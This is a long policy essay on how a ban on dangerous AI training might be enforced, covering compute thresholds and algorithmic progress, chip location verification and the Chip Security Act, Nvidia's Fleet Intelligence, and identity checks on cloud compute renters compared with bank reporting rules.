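Whether inspectors could leave ordinary computer owners alone depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model. Supporters of the draft agreement think monitoring could be limited to data centers and a few large private clusters. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as training methods improve, monitoring would have to cover ever smaller machines. The draft's own figures allow a rough estimate of how long that would take.

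### The arithmetic of 16 chips

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP but leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so Scher and colleagues worked out how long such a cluster would take to break the ban. An H100's 990 trillion operations a second are on 16-bit numbers, and it performs twice as many on less precise 8-bit ones. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the drafters assumed that they reach half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s then perform:

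16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed the cluster reaches the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might notice it. But MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable."

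Smaller clusters are harder to find. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw around 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Satellites could not detect that, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches of private premises. The drafters set the limit at 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they say it might have to drop to eight.

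One of the drafters guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, according to MIRI, though the number should fall as chips wear out. A single operator with 10,000 of them could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a little over a day. At the start of a ban, then, hidden stockpiles would be a much bigger problem than hobbyists. The search also gets larger the longer governments wait. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

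### When a gaming card catches up

The draft's figure for progress in training methods, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, comes from a 2024 estimate. At that rate, matching what 16 H100s can do today would take 5.3 H100s after one year, 1.8 after two, and 0.6 after three. The equivalent of today's limit would fit in one standard server after one year, and in a desktop computer with three good gaming cards after three.

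In about four years, a single gaming card could match what 16 H100s do today if efficiency triples every year. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end card released in 2025, performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a fifth as many as an H100, so it now takes about 76 of them to match 16 H100s. Efficiency that triples every year improves 76-fold in 3.9 years. For now, one such card running at half its 8-bit peak would need about 18 months to reach the reporting threshold and 150 years to reach the threshold for the ban.

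This estimate compares only speed. Training also needs enough memory to hold the model, and the card has 32 gigabytes while 16 H100s have 1,280, so four years may be too short. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, work that takes $500,000 worth of chips today would take about $8,400 worth in three years.

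The threefold rate is uncertain, and some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale, then compared their capability with their training compute. It estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. The estimate depends on how much extra compute improves a model, which the researchers could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied a fourfold fall and another a 20-fold fall.

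MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. One way of averaging the data gave a 60-fold drop per year, and another gave a 16-fold drop. The paper forecasts a drop of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure falls between 2 and 200. Some of this speed may come from training small models on the answers of larger ones, which would not help anyone build the first dangerous model.

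Other estimates are closer to the draft's figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year.

The table applies some of these rates to today's limit of 16 H100s.

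| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | H100s needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 10.7 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 2.4 years |
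| 20-fold | MIRI | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.4 years |

Algorithmic progress may help small training runs less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but perhaps only a 20-fold gain for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP. At that slower pace, a gaming card would need more than 14 years to catch up. But a gaming card performs 10^16 operations in under a minute, so months of training on one would be a much larger run, and the gains would probably be larger too.

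Progress can also come suddenly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to methods shared across the industry over the period it studied. But it found that the compute needed for the same capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers, partly because of methods they keep secret. A leak of the most efficient developer's methods could close most of the 76-fold gap for someone who had been using the least efficient ones.

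A gaming card that catches up with today's 16 H100s in four years will not necessarily be dangerous. It could train, over two years, the kind of model that 10^24 FLOP produces now, and the draft would let people keep using existing models larger than that. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Suppose it took 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, about ten times the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. If efficiency tripled every year, 16 H100s would be able to complete such a run in two years of computing if they started about six years from now, and a gaming card could do the same starting about ten years from now. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, those waits would fall to about four and six years. Unless progress slowed, a ban meant to last for decades would still be in force on all of these dates.

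### Trading privacy for free inquiry

The draft's restrictions on research are meant to stop that progress. If they worked, the limit could stay at 16 H100s and inspectors would have no reason to look at home computers. In effect, the draft would protect the privacy of people with home computers by restricting a much smaller group of researchers.

The exchange looks favorable in terms of numbers, but the research in question has lawful uses. Methods that might one day let someone train a dangerous model on a gaming graphics card also make AI cheaper to use and let a small university do work that would otherwise need a large company's hardware. People outside the field would lose some of these benefits without knowing it.

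The restrictions would also have to be very effective. One of the drafters roughly guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on advanced AI, progress in training methods would fall to about a third of its current rate. That would triple the times in the table, so a gaming card would catch up in about 12 years at the draft's rate and about four at the 20-fold rate. Delaying that for 30 years would require keeping efficiency gains to about 15 percent a year or less, so the restrictions would have to cover well over 500 people.

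Controls on chips alone could not stop AI innovation. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, so the proposed hardware limits would have blocked only around a third. Many ideas still need a large-scale test before anyone can rely on them, and inspectors could look for unapproved methods in the runs they monitor. But one idea, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which Scher and colleagues equate to around two years of ordinary progress. They warn that another such advance might come with little notice.

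If the research limits failed, researchers would have lost some of their freedom, and inspectors could still have to move on to smaller machines.

### What could break the bargain

Small computers could matter even without better efficiency if people found ways to combine them. The chips in a training run usually need very fast connections, so training happens in large buildings. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of a model on part of the data, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that this can cut communication by a factor of as much as 500. Start-ups have already trained models with around ten billion adjustable numbers over ordinary internet connections, using chips on different continents. Those models performed worse than others of similar size, and spreading out the work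 does not reduce the total computation.

MIRI concluded from simulations that training spread over small sites could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, though the largest runs would take billions of dollars' worth of hardware. In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a memory limit to the definition of a covered cluster. It argues that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites and that some of the technicians would probably report it. The new limit would also affect more lawful owners. Gaming cards have a lot of memory for their speed, so an animation studio could keep only about half as many RTX 5090s in one building before having to register them.

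Other countermeasures would affect people who own no AI chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that point to distributed training, although a skilled operator might disguise them. To find those patterns, providers would have to analyze metadata about other customers' traffic. Monitoring would extend far beyond data centers even if the 16-chip limit stayed the same.

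The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller thinks governing AI compute is unrealistic because it is "just distributed computing," and governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest skeptical position and warns that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Mueller's conclusion is too strong for now, because a network big enough to train a leading model would still be an enormous project with many suppliers and staff.

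Models can also gain capability after training by working for longer on each problem. If that made an existing model dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training. However, Barnett notes that so much extra computation might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

The open release of a dangerous model would be harder to contain. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If someone published or stole a model that was dangerous to run, inspectors would have to worry about every machine that could run it. Barnett thinks an unmonitored cluster would very likely be large enough to run such a model. Governments also have no reliable way to confirm that everyone has deleted their copies.

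A model that could do AI research could have much the same effect, even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe itself. The draft's research limits are plausible largely because few people have the necessary skills, and such a model would supply those skills to anyone who could run it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the chance that progress in AI software would keep accelerating after AI took over the research at about 60 percent. It also estimates that training could become around 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, far more than the 76-fold gain that would let a gaming card match what 16 H100s can do today. If such a model existed, restricting human researchers would do little to avoid the need to inspect private computers, because a small private cluster could continue the research by itself.

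## Tracking the location of every AI chip

To enforce a ban on clusters of any size, officials would first have to know where the chips were. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS, the bureau that runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. In one case, smugglers took six months to move more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China, Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

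US authorities have already hidden tracking devices in chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. This resembles ordinary detective work because it starts from suspicion of a particular shipment. Under location verification, owners would know about the checks, but the authorities would check every covered chip, including those whose owners nobody suspects.

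### How a chip shows where it is

GPS is a poor tool for this because its signals rarely reach the inside of a data center and a smuggler can fake them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended measuring delay instead in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). The check has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip gets a secret key, which it uses to sign messages. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
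2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from this chip's key. Because nobody could have guessed the number, it also shows that the chip signed only after the challenge arrived.
5. The server converts the time the exchange took into a maximum distance.

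The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that advanced chips can already produce attestations, which are signed statements about themselves, and that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

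A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and signing the reply takes time.

Because a reply cannot travel faster than light, an owner who tampers with its timing can only delay it. Delay makes a chip look farther away than it is, so it cannot make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. IAPS therefore considers the method hard to fake, though much less precise than GPS.

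Suppose the United States has licensed a chip for a data center in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server is in Singapore. If the chip replies to the server within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, around 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber and about 17 even by a direct radio link, at 300 km per millisecond.

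A slow reply proves much less. A delay of thirty milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a busy network. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post about the method, identifies congestion as a source of false alarms. Repeating the check helps because the server can use the shortest delay it has recorded, which congestion has affected least. It is harder to rule out a country just across a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and the chip might spend much of that time signing its reply.

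### What the replies give away

According to Transformer, the reply discloses neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing. A hospital could therefore answer these challenges without exposing patient records.

Repeated checks would still build up a record of roughly where each chip was, when it was online and when it moved, and a register of owners would link that record to a name. A company's record would show how fast it was expanding and when its machines had failed, which a competitor would want to know. A thief or a foreign intelligence service might want the whole database.

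Good design could avoid some of this. The authorities only need to know whether a chip is still where it should be, so the operator could store that answer and delete the timings. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive check that confirms only that a group of chips is still together.

Authorities also can't learn much about who is using a chip from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A landmark server would record the same data in both cases, so the authorities would still need to check customers' identities.

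### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favored pings, the challenge-and-reply check described above, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. These two methods did better than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and better than inventory software and inspections by mail or video. Pings would cost less than physical inspections and would scale better as the number of chips grew.

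CSET calls the cost of such a system "feasible but non-trivial." IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's plan also needs inspectors, and software does little to reduce the cost of sending them to data centers around the world.

CSET recommends letting companies try different methods at first. BIS could then require the best ones. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest in reporting missing ones. These arrangements would make the system harder to evade. They would also put the locations of the world's AI hardware in one place, so the operator's rules on access and deletion would be very important.

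Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, in CSET's view, but they have serious shortcomings that have had too little attention. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key it uses to answer these checks. A smuggler could then send the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer on time with the stolen key. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in the hardware instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but it would need much larger tests before anyone relied on it.

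Chips without an internet connection cannot respond to the landmark server's pings. Some owners disconnect their machines for good reasons, such as security, but the server cannot distinguish their chips from broken or stolen ones. If the authorities were checking a million chips and one in a thousand stopped responding each month, they would have 1,000 cases a month to follow up, and some would require a visit. An inspector inside a building sees far more than a ping reveals, so the system's effect on privacy depends partly on how often it raises false alarms.

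Location tracking can produce leads on some smugglers, which helps enforce export controls, but a ban would also require finding hidden clusters. Landmark servers can check the locations only of chips on record, so they would miss the thousands that owners never declared.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill that would legally require location checks. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the sponsors, said the vote was unanimous, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

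Supporters then tried to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the plan and accused the United States of politicizing trade (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, and the president has to sign it.

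The March text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose among about four kinds, including pings and periodic on-site audits. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from IAPS, lists several methods that officials could introduce in about a year, which suggests the deadline is realistic. But Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits would be "periodic," with no requirement that they be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

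The bill would require location checks only for chips abroad, which makes it a limited model for a ban. A ban would also have to cover American universities and companies that use chips at home, and their objections would carry more weight in Congress than those of data-center owners in Malaysia.

Industry groups oppose the bill, including two that count Nvidia as a member. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, and the Information Technology Industry Council argues that the chip measures could harm American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Other trade groups want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it.

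Foster says that Nvidia was more optimistic in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, Foster recalled the company's representatives answering the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in this version of events, but is also a physicist who has designed chips. Other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop." According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something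 similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

### Nvidia's own tracking system

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. The company will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there.

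The number is small for the industry, since a single very large data center can hold as many chips, but it weakens the claim that tracking cannot work at scale. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the requirement was a change of course for Nvidia, which had opposed tighter controls.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool that customers could use to monitor their chips' performance across several data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Within a year, some customers had to use it as a condition of doing business, so their consent was not entirely free. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at an American reseller with a base in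 Malaysia who worried that new export rules were burdening honest customers, but who would promise to install the software if that helped get customers approved.

Fleet Intelligence can also disclose more than a chip's location. It lets customers view all their chips, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. Health data from AI chips commonly include temperature and power consumption, and a record of power consumption shows when a chip is working hard. A government could ask for only the location, but combining these functions in one program makes it easier to ask for everything. Nvidia has made the tool open source, so outsiders can at least examine the code.

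### The H20 dispute

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator said that US AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed tracking and remote-shutdown features in the company's chips, according to a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that its owner has not authorized.

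Nvidia's answer was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hardware kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He considered features such as remotely wiping a lost phone different because they were optional software under the user's control.

China had reason to worry even without finding a backdoor, because American lawmakers were publicly proposing to track Nvidia's chips and a buyer could reasonably wonder what would come next. Nvidia distinguishes between software that an owner chooses and hardware that an owner cannot refuse. That distinction is useful, but it no longer fits every customer, because some now have to install Fleet Intelligence.

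The dispute would be more serious under a ban, because the United States and China would both have to trust the results. Neither government is likely to accept readings from servers that only the other controls. Each could run its own landmark servers and use the speed of light to calculate distances independently. Trusting the keys would be harder, because the manufacturer puts them into the chips. China would have to trust an American company's keys, and the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Inspectors from both sides could watch the keys being made, but they would need access to highly secretive factories.

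### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

A chip can report its location without accepting commands to shut down, though public arguments often treat tracking and remote shutdown as a single technology. After a mistaken location check, an innocent owner has to answer questions or admit an inspector, whereas a mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital's computers before anyone had reviewed the case.

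A hacker who stole the location records would learn where the chips were, while one who stole the keys to a shutdown system could turn off large numbers of them at once. A government could also use a shutdown system to turn off rented chips that a newspaper or a political opponent relied on, and it might not need a court's permission.

There are two main ways to disable a chip remotely. A kill switch stops the chip when it receives an order to shut down. An operating license stops it unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue. Smugglers could defeat a kill switch by taking the chip offline, but a license would eventually expire. Licenses are therefore more useful to an enforcer, but they are also more dangerous to everyone else because a failure at the licensing office could halt machines that nobody meant to stop.

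In 2025 Foster told Reuters of a plan for rules that would track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act requires only the tracking. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which operators of advanced chips would need a license and a chip could not connect until someone had verified it. Tracking can easily lead to disabling unlicensed chips, because a chip that already proves its identity to a server has much of what a licensing system needs.

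A ban does not strictly require disabling chips remotely. Under the draft agreement, owners would switch off chips that inspectors could not verify, which would leave time for an appeal and someone to hold responsible. An automatic lock would be faster, but it would mainly be useful against owners who had hidden their chips from inspectors, and those owners would have the strongest reason to remove it.

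### Data-center chips and personal computers

A register limited to data-center chips would mostly list companies, universities and government agencies, along with buildings whose locations are often public already.

As introduced in the Senate, the Chip Security Act would cover high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Those categories depend largely on performance, so they can include the fastest gaming cards. For that reason, the United States restricted exports to China of the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, in 2023. As gaming cards improve, lawmakers would have to exempt them or track more of them.

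A register that included personal hardware would be much more intrusive, even if it used the same pings. One company may own 100,000 chips in a data center, while 100,000 gaming cards might have nearly as many owners. A desktop computer is usually in somebody's home, and a laptop travels with its user. Hourly checks that show only routine maintenance in a data center would show when a person went to bed, left for the weekend or moved abroad. If a student unplugged a computer for the summer, the server would stop receiving pings, just as it would if the chip had been stolen, and an official might have to visit the house to find out which had happened.

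## Identity checks on people who rent computing power

A developer legally barred from buying chips can rent them instead, because a registered chip's users can change hourly even if the chip stays in its declared building for years. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its supply of advanced AI compute by about 60 percent.

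The US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, a Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Shenzhen. A ban on advanced AI would have the same gap if it didn't require identity checks on people who rent computing power.

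### How a check would work

Identity checks for people who rent computing power are modeled on banking rules. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that American cloud providers verify their largest AI customers, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones to the government. Officials and industry would set a compute threshold meant to cover only developers of the most advanced models, and would adjust it over time. Egan and Heim considered this more flexible than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while a seller cannot easily get a chip back.

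In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader check. It covered foreign customers of American companies that rent out basic computing, storage or networks, and it had no minimum size, so even a free trial counted. The check had six steps:

1. The provider finds out whether a customer is American or foreign, which means asking everybody.
2. It collects each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details. It also logs the internet addresses the customer connects from, with the date and time.
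3. If the customer is a company, the provider identifies its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. The proposal counted anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership.
4. The provider verifies these details using identity documents or other records.
5. If a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider reports it to the Commerce Department within 15 days.
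6. The provider keeps the file for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it.

The provider would hold most of the files and limit outsiders' access to them. Reports on AI training would go to the department, which could ask follow-up questions.

Step 3 is the hardest. Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent chips and its only shareholder is a holding company in Cyprus. The provider has to find out who owns the holding company, and the owner may be yet another company elsewhere. If five partners each owned 20 percent, all would fall below the 25 percent threshold, so the provider would also have to judge whether any of them actually controlled the company.

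The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Global Network Initiative objected on privacy grounds, and the department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reports. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term and remained in place.

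### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is narrower. It applies to companies that export or pass on advanced chips, and through them to the data centers that use the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide "significant" compute to companies tied to China, Macau or an embargoed country. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center may need a license if it takes on a large Chinese customer a year after buying its chips. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to comply.

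"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several that work as a single system. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

That is about 47 times the draft agreement's limit for an unmonitored cluster. If 760 H100s ran at half their 8-bit peak, as the drafters assume, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still complete a training run that the draft agreement would ban. The threshold may suit a rule meant to slow China's largest developers, but a ban would need a much lower one.

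Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to conduct "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A data center in Brazil therefore has to ask even its Brazilian customers who owns them, because it cannot otherwise tell which of them have a Chinese parent company. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that BIS also made licenses for certain chip sales to China conditional on buyers vetting their own customers, to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely.

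The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also requires a license to ship chips to five countries considered at high risk of smuggling, including Singapore and Malaysia, but waives this requirement for buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports.

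BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is an "interim final" rule, which skips much of the usual process, so cloud customers had no chance to object before the checks began. Kapoor and Narayanan count this kind of shortcut as a mark of extraordinary regulation. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

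A separate BIS rule gives some idea of the likely burden. It extends trade restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by firms on American blacklists. An exporter that knows of a blacklisted owner must work out the exact percentage that owner holds or get a license, according to Paul Weiss. BIS suspended the rule until November 2026. In August of that year, Parker Poe (2026) warned that companies would have to trace ownership even for routine cloud services, and that no commercial screening tool could add up stakes held by owners on different lists. European privacy law and Chinese sanctions law might also forbid companies from obtaining the information. A cloud provider might then have to break one country's law to obey another's, or turn the customer away.

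### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer and wider powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It would let BIS require licenses for remote access to any export-controlled technology and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Latham & Watkins report that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage.

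The two versions would affect very different numbers of people. The Senate text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure by governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS want it to cover managed platforms too, because a customer can train a model on one without handling the underlying machines. The House text appears to cover finished software that people use over the internet, including chatbots. IAPS warn that a law this broad could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services."

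A 2026 dispute shows how identity checks could reach individuals. The Secretary of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic shut down access. To keep serving Americans under such an order, a company would have to determine every user's nationality, including that of people who only wanted help with an essay.

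Other proposals differ on whether cloud providers' cooperation should be mandatory. A draft bill from the U.S. Congress (2026) would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers and, in some cases, pass the results to the intelligence agencies. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would instead let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That would be cheaper for providers, but they could still report customers they wrongly suspected.

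### Fifty years of bank reports

Banks have done this kind of work for half a century. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, they must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and never tied it to inflation. $10,000 then had the buying power of about $73,000 in 2023, so a rule aimed at unusually large sums now covers people who sell a used car for cash.

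Financial firms and other businesses filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. They also filed 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, and the law forbids a bank to tell the customer about those. In 2020, journalists published an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5 percent of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. Raising the threshold in line with inflation would have eliminated around 90 percent of the filings. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators said in 2023 that the main suspect had a related bank report in more than 83 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution. This suggests that investigators find the database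 worth searching, although a related report may have added nothing to the case. The GAO's figure is the better guide to how the reporting affects innocent people, since nearly all of them end up in files that nobody reads.

A fixed compute threshold would become outdated much faster than the cash threshold, which lost about six-sevenths of its real value in 51 years. If computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, the price of the hardware needed to cross the compute threshold would fall by six-sevenths in less than eight years.

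Congress could fix the cash threshold by raising it. Egan and Heim's threshold could also rise, because they wanted to identify only the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing. But under a ban, the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. The 760 H100s in the November rule would cost about $24 million at 2025 prices. If officials cut the threshold to a third of its level each year to keep pace, and hardware kept getting cheaper, about $400,000 worth of chips would exceed it in three years. A renter could exceed it for far less money by using those chips for a few weeks.

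Bank customers have split up their deposits to stay under the reporting limit, and doing so for that purpose is now a crime. An AI developer could similarly spread a project over several cloud companies. Each company would see only a modest customer, and the companies would have to share their records with one another or with the government to discover how much computing power the project used in total.

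### Whether the Constitution protects cloud records

The Bank Secrecy Act also led to one of the main American precedents on customer records. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery obtained a suspect's checks and deposit slips from two banks, which had kept them because the Act required it. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the suspect had no Fourth Amendment right in those papers because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company.

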